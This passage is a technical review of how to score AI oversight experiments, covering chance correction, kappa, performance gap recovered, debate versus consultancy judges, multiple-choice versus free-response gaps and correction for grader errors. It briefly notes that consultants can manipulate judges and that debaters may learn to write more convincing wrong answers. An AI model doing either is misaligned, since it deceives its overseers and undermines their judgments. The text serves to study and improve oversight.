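The match could be partly a coincidence, because the prompts differ and one of the six subsets in *RewardBench 2* has several right answers and its own scoring rule. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves that subset out and reports a larger fall for a judge based on Qwen3-4B, from 82.3 to 54.4 percent. This is below the graded-evidence prediction of 65 percent, which suggests that the new prompts were also harder for this judge. Researchers could settle the question by measuring accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong response. A reward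 model scores each response on its own, so they could calculate its pairwise accuracy from existing scores.

Malik and colleagues also evaluated language models as judges, in some cases by asking them to score each response from 1 to 10. These judges often gave several responses the same score, and a tie for first place earned partial credit. A judge that gave all four responses the same score received a quarter of a point, which kept the chance level at 25 percent.

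To test how much a supervisor's accuracy affects the model it trains, Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of the 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reward models with four-option accuracies from about 50 to 69 percent raised that average to around 60. They had trained three others on reversed preferences to make them inaccurate. Of these, the one with 42 percent accuracy still raised the average to 56.4. The one with 22 percent, which is close to chance, left it almost unchanged at 54.2, and the one with 6 percent lowered it to 38.0.

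The five remaining reward models had accuracies of 66 to 73 percent, but the language model reached only 54.5 to 58.5 percent with them. These reward models came from a different base model or had learned from a different set of prompts. A supervisor can therefore score well above chance on a benchmark and still be a poor supervisor for a particular student.

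## Which normalized score to report

In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent and model judges' accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Both gains are 28 points, but the human gain is larger on several common measures of improvement calculated from these published accuracies.

| Measure | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | 28 points | 28 points |
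| Chance-corrected gain | 56 points (20 to 76) | 56 points (−4 to 52) |
| Gain in d′ | 1.30 (0.36 to 1.66) | 1.07 (−0.07 to 1.00) |
| Share of errors removed | 70% | 54% |
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | 97% | 63% |

Chance-corrected accuracy, the share of errors removed and PGR all have the form

(score − baseline)/(ceiling − baseline).

Chance-corrected accuracy uses the expected score from guessing as its baseline and a perfect score as its ceiling. The share of errors removed has the same ceiling, but its baseline is the unaided judge's score. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also uses the unaided judge's score as its baseline, but its ceiling is the score with full information.

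The first two rows of the table agree because neither adjusts for the judges' unaided accuracy. Unaided people got 40 percent of the questions wrong and unaided models 52 percent, so the same 28-point gain in accuracy removed a larger share of the human errors. The gain in d′ is larger for people because a given rise in accuracy requires a larger rise in d′ near 100 percent than near 50.

The human PGR depends heavily on the ceiling of 89 percent. Khan and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, and it comes from a four-option test. In the know-or-guess model, 89 percent with four options corresponds to about 93 percent with two, which would lower the PGR to 86 percent. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the PGR would be 70 percent, the same as the share of errors removed. The unaided score matters much less here. If it were 70 percent instead of 60, the raw gain would shrink to 18 points,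 but the PGR would still be 95 percent.

The difference between the two gains in d′ is also too small to distinguish from zero. By a rough calculation that counts one judgment per question, the difference is 0.23, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.2.

### Properties of each measure

| Measure | Assumption | Score of a guesser | Comparable across option counts? | Where it becomes unstable |
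|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | Lucky answers count in full | 1/m | No | Nowhere |
| Accuracy minus chance | Same, with the zero moved | 0 | No, the maximum is 1 − 1/m | Nowhere |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | Judges know or guess | 0 | Yes, if the assumption holds | Nowhere, but its error bars are widest with two options |
| d′ | Normal impressions with equal spread, no slot preference | 0 | Yes, if the assumption holds | Near 0 and 100% |
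| Share of errors removed | Every error is removable | 0 or less | Yes, if judges know or guess | When the unaided judge is nearly perfect |
| PGR | The ceiling fits the judge and the questions | 0 or less | Yes, if judges know or guess | When baseline and ceiling are close |
| Cohen's kappa | Verdicts given blindly at the judge's own rates are the right baseline | 0 | Partly | When one verdict dominates |

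A guesser scores 0 in the error and PGR rows only if the unaided judge also guesses. If the unaided judge scores 60 percent on two-option questions, a guesser makes 25 percent more errors than the judge, which is an error reduction of −25 percent.

The measure d′ is unstable at high scores and infinite at a perfect score. On a 47-question test, one more right answer raises d′ by about 0.08 for a judge who has 24 right, but by about 0.43 for a judge who has 45 right.

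None of these measures can replace the raw scores. Readers can calculate most of the measures themselves if a paper reports the number of options and questions, along with raw accuracy for the unaided judge, each protocol and the judge with full information. In two-option studies, chance-corrected accuracy is usually the safest headline figure, because it needs no estimate of a ceiling and stays finite when the judge's accuracy is 100 percent.

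### Subtracting chance, dividing by it and rescaling

Different papers use the name "normalized accuracy" for different formulas. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested the language model Gopher on 62 tasks whose questions had between two and 34 options. It subtracted the chance level from the score on each question but did not rescale the result. *STEER* (2024), a benchmark of economic reasoning, subtracts the chance level and then divides by it. This table shows the effect on the score of a judge who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest.

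| Options | Raw accuracy | Minus chance | Minus chance, divided by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25 points | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 62.5% | 37.5 points | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 34 | 51.5% | 48.5 points | 16.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting chance from accuracy gives guessers an expected score of zero on every question, but the same knowledge still earns a higher score when there are more options. Dividing the difference by chance, as *STEER* does, increases this effect. *STEER* describes its score as lying between −1 and 1, which is true only with two options, where its formula matches the usual correction for guessing. With four options, a perfect score would be 3.

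Rae and colleagues report that subtracting the chance level left the broad pattern of their results unchanged, although the adjusted scores correlated better with the logarithm of model size. Within one task, subtraction lowers every model's average by the same amount, so it cannot change the correlation. The improvement presumably comes from pooling tasks with different chance levels.

### Tests with mixed option counts

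When questions differ in their number of options, an experimenter can correct each question for guessing or correct the average score once. Fan and colleagues in MUSEBENCH and Raman and colleagues in STEER-ME correct each question, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1/(m − 1), where m is the question's number of options. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026) instead averages the chance levels of all questions in a subset and uses that average to correct the subset's accuracy.

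The two methods weight questions differently. After per-question correction, a right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one on a two-option question, but only 1.33 points more on a four-option question. Per-question correction therefore gives the most weight to the questions that are easiest to guess. In this computed example, half of the questions have two options and half have four.

| Judge | Two options | Four options | Raw average | Average corrected once | Corrected per question |
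|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% | 60% | 36% | 40% |
| Second | 60% | 64% | 62% | 39% | 36% |

The second judge leads on raw accuracy and on the single correction, but the first leads after per-question correction. Both rankings are valid, but the scores measure different things. If the know-or-guess model holds, per-question correction estimates the average share of answers a judge knows. If the model does not hold, the extra weight on two-option questions has little justification, and it is better to report each format separately.

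Questions with several right answers need a different chance level. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* counts a prediction as correct only if it contains exactly the right set of options. Random selection, given the number of options and of right answers, would succeed on 4.47 percent of the 531 questions that span separate recordings. Correcting for a chance level this low makes little difference, lowering a raw score of 40 percent to 37 percent.

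### Chance levels for judges who favour one verdict

In the accept-or-reject format, a uniform guesser is often the wrong comparison. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets the chance level at the accuracy of the best constant answer, so a model that ignores its input can score at most 0.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, sets the chance level from the raters' own habits. Its formula is

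κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same mix of verdicts but without regard to the other's. With the answer key as one of the raters, p_e is the expected accuracy of a judge who accepts the same share of answers blindly.

The three chance levels give very different corrected scores. This table uses the judges in open consultancy from the earlier computed example, where the consultant is right 84 percent of the time.

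| Judge | Accuracy | Corrected for coin tosses | Kappa | Corrected for the best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.13 |
| Believes everything | 84% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Somewhat discerning | 82% | 0.64 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| More discerning | 88% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The usual correction gives a high score to the judge who checks nothing, whereas kappa gives that judge zero. Kappa also shows that the somewhat discerning judge can tell right consultants from wrong ones, so it is the better measure for deciding whether a judge discriminates at all. The constant-answer baseline is better for deciding whether to use the judge, because it shows that a user would still get more right answers by trusting the consultant than by following the somewhat discerning judge.

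Kappa has the drawback of depending on how common right answers are. A judge who accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.70 when half of the answers are right and 0.39 when 95 percent are. This problem disappears on two-option questions if the right answer appears equally often in each position. The agreement expected by chance is then 50 percent however strongly the judge prefers one position, so kappa equals chance-corrected accuracy.

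Another way to handle a judge's tendency to accept or reject answers is to weight the questions. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025) includes a medical task in which a model sees a proposed answer and must either accept it or pick the right one from the remaining options. If there are m options and a model guesses, accepting a fraction a of proposals, it is right on a fraction a of the questions with a correct proposal and (1 − a)/(m − 1) of the others. Weighting the first group by 1/m and the second by 1 − 1/m makes the expected score 1/m for every value of a. With two options, the weighted score is balanced accuracy.

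### Agreement without an answer key

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, applied a chance correction to a model's agreement with itself. They asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. Their score is

(agreement − chance)/(1 − chance),

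with a chance level of 1/2 for yes-or-no tests and 1/K for tests that require a specific choice among K options.

This fixed chance level makes the score sensitive to a tendency to answer yes. Suppose a model is asked for valid examples in one test and invalid ones in another, and later labels every example valid. Its corrected agreement is 1 on the first test and −1 on the second. These average to zero, which is reasonable, but only because the negative score counts in full. Mancoridis and Hitzig keep negative scores, and acknowledge that they have not fully separated self-consistency from a tendency to agree. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.64 on valid examples and −0.44 on invalid ones.

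Kappa would not help on either test alone. If every output should get a "yes", expected agreement always equals observed agreement, so kappa is zero for any model that ever says no. An experimenter would have to pool valid and invalid examples before computing kappa.

High agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with greater self-consistency repeated clinician-confirmed medical mistakes more often. A chance correction removes the agreement that guessing would produce, but not the agreement that comes from making the same mistake twice.

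### Scoring a protocol by the advantage it gives the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing protocols, however one normalizes it. A protocol used in training should make honesty pay, so they propose to measure how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. Let p_T be the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_F the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that. The agent score difference is

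log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

Two examples motivate the proposal. The first is a judge who believes whatever answer an agent chooses. This judge scores well with honest agents but provides no oversight, and its agent score difference is zero because an agent scores as well by lying as by telling the truth. The second is assigned consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues had also noted is a weak baseline for debate.

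Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept judge accuracy as a score for debates in which identical debaters write their arguments simultaneously. Both answers have a defender, so the judge reads the same transcript whichever answer the agent defends. Then p_F = 1 − p_T, and the agent score difference is the log-odds of the right answer. In consultancy, the transcript depends on which answer the agent defends, and p_F can take any value. They conclude that earlier studies were wrong to compare debate with consultancy by judge accuracy.

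These invented cases test the argument. The fourth column shows the average probability the judge assigns to the right answer when the agent argues for each answer half the time.

| Protocol and judge | p_T | p_F | Average probability for the right answer | p_T − p_F | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Consultancy, trusting | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.29 |
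| Consultancy, distrustful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| Debate, weak | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Debate, stronger | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.85 |

The three protocols at 60 percent have different agent score differences only because the score uses a logarithm, which is also why the distrustful consultancy has a larger difference than the stronger debate. Without the logarithm, the truthful agent's advantage is p_T − p_F, which equals twice the average probability minus 1 in both debate and consultancy. This is the usual correction for guessing, applied to probabilities.

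The best reply is therefore that judge accuracy already measures the advantage of telling the truth in assigned consultancy, provided that the agent's reward is linear. If the agent earns a point whenever the judge sides with it, this advantage is f_c − f_i, the rate at which judges follow correct consultants minus the rate at which they follow incorrect ones. For Khan and colleagues' model judges, the advantage is 52 points in debate and 8 in consultancy, so their comparison holds. A logarithmic reward could change the order of the two protocols, but anyone who used one would need to justify that choice separately.

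Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues in fact recommend a Brier version of their measure in practice, because the logarithm can become infinite. As printed, that version simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F). If their experiment used this formula, its results translate directly into average probabilities:

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier) | Average probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84 to 86% |
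| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57 to 59% |

The two columns rank the protocols in the same order. The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems and a single judge, GPT-4o-mini. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call it small and demonstrative. They attribute the low scores for consultancy to the judge's questions, which seemed to make the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions from the agents who gave a single argument, so the questions may not be the cause.

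Their objection is stronger in open consultancy, where a judge who checks nothing can still score well if the agents are honest, and when a badly placed cutoff hides differences in the judge's probabilities. Experimenters can avoid both problems by having each agent argue both sides of every question and reporting p_T and p_F separately.

### Testing a gain against chance and against the unaided judge

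A debate judge's score needs to be tested against both chance and the same judge's score without debate. A judge who gets 66 of 100 two-option questions right is clearly above chance (p of about 0.002), but the debates have not helped if the same judge gets 70 right alone. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, people improved on their own earlier answers but did not end clearly above 50 percent.

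The experimenter can compare the judge's scores with and without debates by using the same questions in both conditions and applying McNemar's test. The test uses only the questions whose outcome changed and checks whether the changes go mostly in one direction. Suppose a judge gets 60 of 100 questions right alone and 72 after debates. If 20 answers changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, p is 0.036. If the changes were 30 and 18, p is about 0.11. A test that treats the two scores as coming from separate questions gives a p of 0.07 in both cases.

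Guessing can change answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In the know-or-guess model, scores of 60 and 72 percent mean that the judge knew 20 answers before and 44 after. If it forgot none, it guessed both times on the other 56 questions, and on average 14 of those answers change to right and 14 to wrong. It also corrects an average of 12 of the 24 answers it newly learned. The expected total is therefore 26 changes to right and 14 to wrong, which gives a p of 0.08.

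*GANDR* (2026), a study of systems that write legal answers, illustrates how imprecise scores on small subsets can be. With 20 to 30 questions per area of law, the confidence intervals were wide, and the main system could be distinguished from its chief rival only in employment law. Over all areas, the paired test gave a p of 0.006, or 0.03 after correction for testing five rivals. On two-option questions, correcting for guessing doubles the width of the interval. For example, 15 right answers out of 25 would have a 95 percent interval of 41 to 77 percent before the correction and −19 to 53 percent after it.

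When testing whether a score is above chance, the number of questions matters more than the number of verdicts. Suppose a judge sees 100 questions in both answer orders and gets 59 percent of the 200 verdicts right. Counted as 200 independent verdicts, this is significantly above chance (p of 0.01). If the judge gave the same answer in both orders every time, there are only 100 independent observations, and p is 0.07. Treating verdicts as independent can also overstate the uncertainty. A judge who always picks the first slot gets exactly one verdict right per question, so its average does not vary at all. Scoring each question as 0, 0.5 or 1 and testing those scores handles both cases. The two runs of an assigned consultancy, one for each answer, also form one unit.

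Judgments are dependent in a similar way when several people judge the same question. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their final phase, from batches of 47 questions. They report that debate beat consultancy with a p-value of 0.001 when judges only read transcripts and 0.048 when judges could also interact with the models. The second result is fragile, since a standard error 1 percent larger would have put the p-value above 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test.

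Mancoridis and Hitzig show how much the grouping of results can affect a p-value. When they allowed for dependence between results on the same concept, the p-value for the link between self-consistency and medical mistakes was below one in a million. When they also allowed for dependence between results from the same model, the standard error more than doubled and the p-value rose to 0.036.

Corrected scores below zero should stay in the data, because replacing them with zero raises a guesser's expected score on 50 two-option questions from 0 to about 6 percent. For Khan and colleagues' model judges, replacing the unaided score of −4 percent with zero would shrink the corrected gain from 56 to 52 points. In MUSEBENCH, GLM-4.5v scored 16, −3, 14 and −4 percent on single-answer questions in the four art categories. Replacing the negative scores with zero would raise its average from 5.6 to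 7.4 percent.

### When normalizing changes a ranking

If all questions have the same number of options, correcting accuracy for guessing keeps judges in the same order, as does subtracting chance, dividing by chance or converting accuracy to d′. If the number of options varies, applying a single correction to each judge's average accuracy also preserves the order, provided every judge answers the same questions.

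The order of gains is less reliable because it can depend on the measure. Suppose one protocol raises a judge's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent and another raises a different judge's from 80 to 95. The first has the larger raw gain (20 points against 15) and the larger corrected gain (40 against 30). The second has the larger gain in d′ (1.14 against 0.74) and removes a larger share of the errors (75 percent against 40). If both judges had started at the same accuracy, all four measures would have ranked the gains in the same order.

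Correcting for chance can also reverse comparisons across formats. A score of 55 percent with two options is higher than 45 percent with four, but the corrected scores are 10 and 27 percent. Kappa can reverse the order of two judges even on identical questions, because its chance level depends on the judge. In the open consultancy example, it ranks the somewhat discerning judge above the one who believes everything, although the judge who believes everything is more accurate.

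Model rankings can differ between overall and chance-corrected accuracy for reasons other than guessing. In MUSEBENCH's tests with audio transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher overall accuracy than Qwen-3.5-Plus (48.3 against 47.3 percent) but a lower chance-corrected accuracy (55.1 against 58.5). The ranking probably reversed because the corrected figure leaves out questions with several right answers, on which Claude led by 28.9 to 23.2 percent.

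## Comparing fixed-option results with free-response accuracy

Experimenters can test the correction for guessing by comparing a model's chance-corrected accuracy on fixed-option questions with its accuracy on the same questions in free response. The two should be equal if the model either knows an answer or guesses. For example, a model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly without options should score 70 percent with four options, because it would guess a quarter of the other 40 percent correctly.

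Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, ran this test on 27 language models and 15 question sets, including MMLU, GSM8K and the hardest part of GPQA. If A is a model's accuracy with m options and F its accuracy without them, their measure is

E = (A − 1/m) − F·(1 − 1/m).

The excess is the score with options minus the know-or-guess prediction. Dividing it by 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of options, gives chance-corrected accuracy minus free-response accuracy.

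Nearly every model scored higher with options than guessing predicts. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and the difference was larger for models trained to reason at length. Guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, and only when a model can't answer any of the questions without options. OpenAI's o3 could gain at most 23 points, because it already answered 77 percent of the questions correctly without options.

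Some of the gap may come from the grading. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with fixed rules for comparing numbers and formulas, and the gap widens whenever a rule rejects a right answer because of its form. They also made a comparison that depends less on these rules, in which models reasoned without the options, then picked one, and got credit if either the free answer or the choice was right. All but one of these models still did better when they had the options from the start, even after the researchers allowed for what the options alone revealed.

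In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) graded free answers by answer matching, in which a second model checks whether an answer means the same as the official one. They compared several ways of grading a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Software can reliably verify answers to these problems, so they could measure how well each method agreed with whether each free answer was correct. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is closely related to Cohen's kappa and is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

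| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Pick the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Ask the model about each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without the official one | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the free answer to the official one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the official one | 0.98 |

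The model's free-response accuracy was about 52 percent. If it had guessed on the problems it could not solve freely, multiple choice would have had a calculated π of about 0.75 instead of 0.26. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model was marked correct on multiple choice for a problem it had not solved freely. From these figures, its accuracy with options was about 76 percent, or 68 percent after correcting for guessing, which is still well above 52. It must have picked the right option on about 60 percent of the problems it could not solve freely, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

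A model asked about each option separately can't compare them. It has to accept the right option and reject every wrong one. This format gave an accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the free-response figure, but a π of only 0.43. A model can therefore have similar average accuracy in two formats while getting different questions right in each.

The pattern also appears on GPQA's hardest questions. Chandak and colleagues report that scores dropped by over 20 percent without options, and that the best models scored 60 percent. Even if that drop is relative rather than in percentage points, a model that scored 60 percent without options would have scored at least 75 percent with them, compared with the 70 percent that guessing predicts. The comparison covers only questions that two people considered specific enough to answer without options. This kind of filtering removed more than half of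 the questions and favoured science and mathematics, so the size of the gap may differ in other subjects.

### How options help besides guessing

Recognizing a right answer is often easier than producing it, and partial knowledge can be enough to rule out the alternatives. Options can also reveal a model's mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions because they usually tried to solve the problem first. If their result was not among the options, they tried again or checked the options one by one. A free-response question would not have shown them that their first result was wrong.

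A model that reaches a wrong result can also pick the right option because it is close to that result. In the study by Raman and colleagues, this explained about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. For two small Gemma 3 models, it explained more than 80 percent. Other models work back from the options, as GPT-4o did when it tried each listed answer in a profit formula. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made.

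Raman and colleagues tested how much models depend on finding the right answer in the list by replacing one option with "none of the above". It replaced the right answer on a quarter of the four-option questions. Reasoning models first answered freely and then chose from these lists. Most scored about 2 to 15 points lower than with ordinary options.

The wording of the options can also give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

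| Question set | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with extra wrong answers written by a language model. This lowered the chance level by 15 points but did not lower the accuracy of a classifier that never saw the question. The extra options apparently differ from right answers in ways a model can learn. The classifier's accuracy measures how much the options alone reveal about the answer. It doesn't measure how much other models' scores depend on these cues, because a model that sees the question may not use them.

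In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) found similar cues in tests of video understanding. One question in the EgoSchema set asks which two materials a person uses to stir paint, and only one of the five options names two. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6 percent on EgoSchema without seeing any of the videos, compared with a chance level of 20 percent.

Cues like these can raise an unaided judge's score in a debate experiment, which leaves less room for the debate to improve it. An experimenter can check for them by giving the judge the two answers without the question. A score well above 50 percent would show that the judge can recognize right answers by their wording.

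### How strict grading changes the gap

The study by Piercy and colleagues shows how much the result of a format comparison can depend on the grader, though it is not about oversight. They used six sets of questions to test Gemini 3.6 Flash and three agents that search a video step by step. Two language models graded each free answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the right option. In the main results, a free answer counted as right if its grade was at least 80. Piercy and colleagues also report averages for other thresholds.

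Accuracy with options averaged about 75 percent, or 66 percent after correcting each question set for its own chance level. The last column compares the corrected figure with free-response accuracy.

| Grade needed | Free-response accuracy | Average gap | Smallest gap | Gap after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.8% | 13.0 points | −1.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 60 | 59.6% | 15.2 points | 0.0 points | 6.7 points |
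| 70 | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 4.0 points | 12.3 points |
| 80 | 45.7% | 29.1 points | 9.7 points | 20.6 points |
| 90 | 32.5% | 42.2 points | 14.5 points | 33.8 points |

At thresholds of 60 or more, free-response accuracy was never higher than fixed-option accuracy in the 48 combinations of question set, system and grader. The average gap more than tripled between the lowest and highest thresholds, even though the answers were the same. The know-or-guess prediction was off by only 4.5 points on average at a threshold of 50, but it was badly wrong at a threshold of 90.

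Neither the lowest threshold in the table, 60, nor the highest, 90, is clearly correct. Under the grading instructions, a count that is off by one gets a grade of 60 to 80, so a threshold of 60 accepts some wrong answers. A threshold of 90 may reject an answer that describes the right event but omits a detail in the official option. Accuracy also depends on the grader. At a threshold of 80, the two graders' accuracy figures for the same answers differed by up to 11.9 points.

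Piercy and colleagues also had another model match each free answer to the closest option without seeing the video. For Gemini on EgoSchema, this raised accuracy from 22.6 or 30.2 percent, depending on the grader, to 73.9 percent, compared with 80.6 percent when Gemini was given the options. Most of its free answers were therefore closest to the right option, even though few earned a grade of 80. But matching does not measure free-response accuracy, because a vague answer can be matched correctly if it is closer to the right option than to the four wrong ones.

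An experiment with the three agents tested whether options help during the search or only at the end. Each agent searched the video without options and saw them only when it had to give its final answer. Its accuracy was within 3.4 points of its ordinary multiple-choice accuracy on every question set. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing an answer from evidence the agent had already collected, and did little to improve the search. But the agents could still reason about the options in the last step, so the experiment does not show whether they recognized the right answer or eliminated the wrong ones.

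### Correcting for the grader's errors

In free response a blind guess almost never succeeds, but a grader can accept a wrong answer. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the grader accepts a share t of its right answers (the true acceptance rate) and a share f of its wrong ones (the false acceptance rate). The observed accuracy is then

observed = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

A model that got everything wrong would still score f, so the false acceptance rate sets a floor much as guessing does. Solving for a gives

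true accuracy = (observed − f)/(t − f).

Suppose the observed accuracy is 50 percent and the grader accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and 95 percent of right ones. The true accuracy is (0.50 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 47 percent.

The usual correction for guessing is a special case. In the know-or-guess model, a fixed-option test accepts every answer an AI knows and 1/m of the rest by luck. Setting t to 1 and f to 1/m gives the formula for chance-corrected accuracy.

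Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace the general formula to a 1978 method for working with imperfect diagnostic tests. They show that an imperfect grader can bias a score in either direction. It overestimates accuracy when the true value is below

f/(f + 1 − t)

and underestimates it above that point. For the grader in the example, the two kinds of error cancel at a true accuracy of 67 percent. Guessing can only inflate a score, because t is then 1 and the crossing point is 100 percent.

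Fixed-option scoring can also reject correct answers. On one of the video sets, the official scoring program gave Gemini 17.3 percent in a run without the videos, far below the chance level of 37.3 percent. The program accepted a bare letter but not a letter in brackets, and 562 of the 868 answers had brackets. With a more flexible program, the same answers scored 50.8 percent. Official answers can also be wrong. People who checked another set, LVBench, for Piercy and colleagues changed the official answer on 20.5 percent of the questions, often by rewriting an option.

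Correcting for grader errors widens the error bars by a factor of 1/(t − f), even if the experimenter knows both rates exactly.

| Source of the error | t − f | Error bars multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Grader in the example | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Guessing among four options | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Guessing between two options | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| A judge with t − f close to zero | 0.094 | 10.6 |

The last row is a real case from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Mistral Large judged biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, and the 95 percent interval for t − f ran from −0.06 to 0.25. If t equals f, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore states the formula only for t larger than f. In assigned consultancy, the same difference is f_c − f_i, the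 judge's chance-corrected accuracy.

Experimenters have to estimate t and f from answers of known quality, which adds more uncertainty. If the grader in the example had marked 500 answers, and the experimenter had estimated t and f from 100 answers known to be right and 100 known to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 6.8 points for the corrected 47 percent, compared with 4.4 points for the raw 50 percent.

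Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Mistral Large's t − f was 0.382 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, about four times its value on Gemma's answers. Fiedler found that using one set of error rates for both models could reverse their ranking and produce an error bar that excluded the true difference.

In an invented example, two models are both right 60 percent of the time. A judge accepts 90 percent of each model's right answers, and it also accepts 20 percent of the first model's wrong answers and 50 percent of the second's. The observed accuracies are 62 and 74 percent. If the experimenter corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on the first model, they become 60 and 77 percent, which widens the false difference from 12 points to 17.

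The same problem can arise in a debate study, because debate may change how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers. The experimenter then has to estimate t and f separately for each protocol. Debaters may also learn during training to write more convincing wrong answers, which would make an estimate of f from before training too low. Even with accurate rates, the formula corrects only the average score, so a model still receives the reward when the judge accepts its wrong answer.

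### Answering freely and judging a free answer

Free-response accuracy can mean how often a model answers correctly without being given options, or how well an overseer can tell whether such an answer is correct. The second measurement still has a chance level, because the overseer either accepts or rejects each answer.

Suppose a strong model answers 80 percent of a set of open questions correctly. A judge accepts 95 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones. An experimenter could report any of these computed figures:

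| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the model's answers that are right | 80% |
| Share of the model's answers that the judge accepts | 90% |
| Share of the judge's verdicts that are right | 82% |
| Judge's balanced accuracy | 62.5% |

Only the last figure shows how poorly the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Correcting it for its chance level of 50 percent gives 25 percent, which again equals t − f.

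Judging an answer is also a different ability from producing one. In the debate study by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the visual puzzles on its own. If it could judge solutions only to the puzzles it could solve, and guessed at random on the rest, its expected balanced accuracy would be 56 percent. Adding a critic improved its verdicts on another model's solutions, and a test of its own puzzle-solving would not have measured that improvement.

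Graders that have an answer key can look like good overseers when they are only good at matching answers to the key. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using the official answer and marking criteria where the examiners had published them. Differences between answers explained 95.6 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between graders explained only 0.2 percent. Six configurations of more capable models gave nearly the same grades.

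Lin then repeated the grading on 12 of the questions with less guidance. Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

| What the judges had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Marking criteria and official answer, where available | 0.880 |
| Official answer only, where available | 0.888 |
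| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the marking criteria made no measurable difference, but removing the official answers as well made judges less consistent and more generous. Judges still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but most of the differences in scores disappeared on questions they could check only against the official answer. More reasoning effort had hardly mattered when judges had the official answers, but without them it brought their grades closer to those they had given with full guidance.

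The experiment is small, no human examiner graded the answers, and it measured reliability rather than accuracy. But Chandak and colleagues found a similar effect on agreement with the truth. DeepSeek-V3's π on the MATH problems was 0.98 when it graded with the official answer and 0.72 without it. When leading models graded answers to two sets of questions from other subjects without the official answers, more than 80 percent of their errors were false acceptances.

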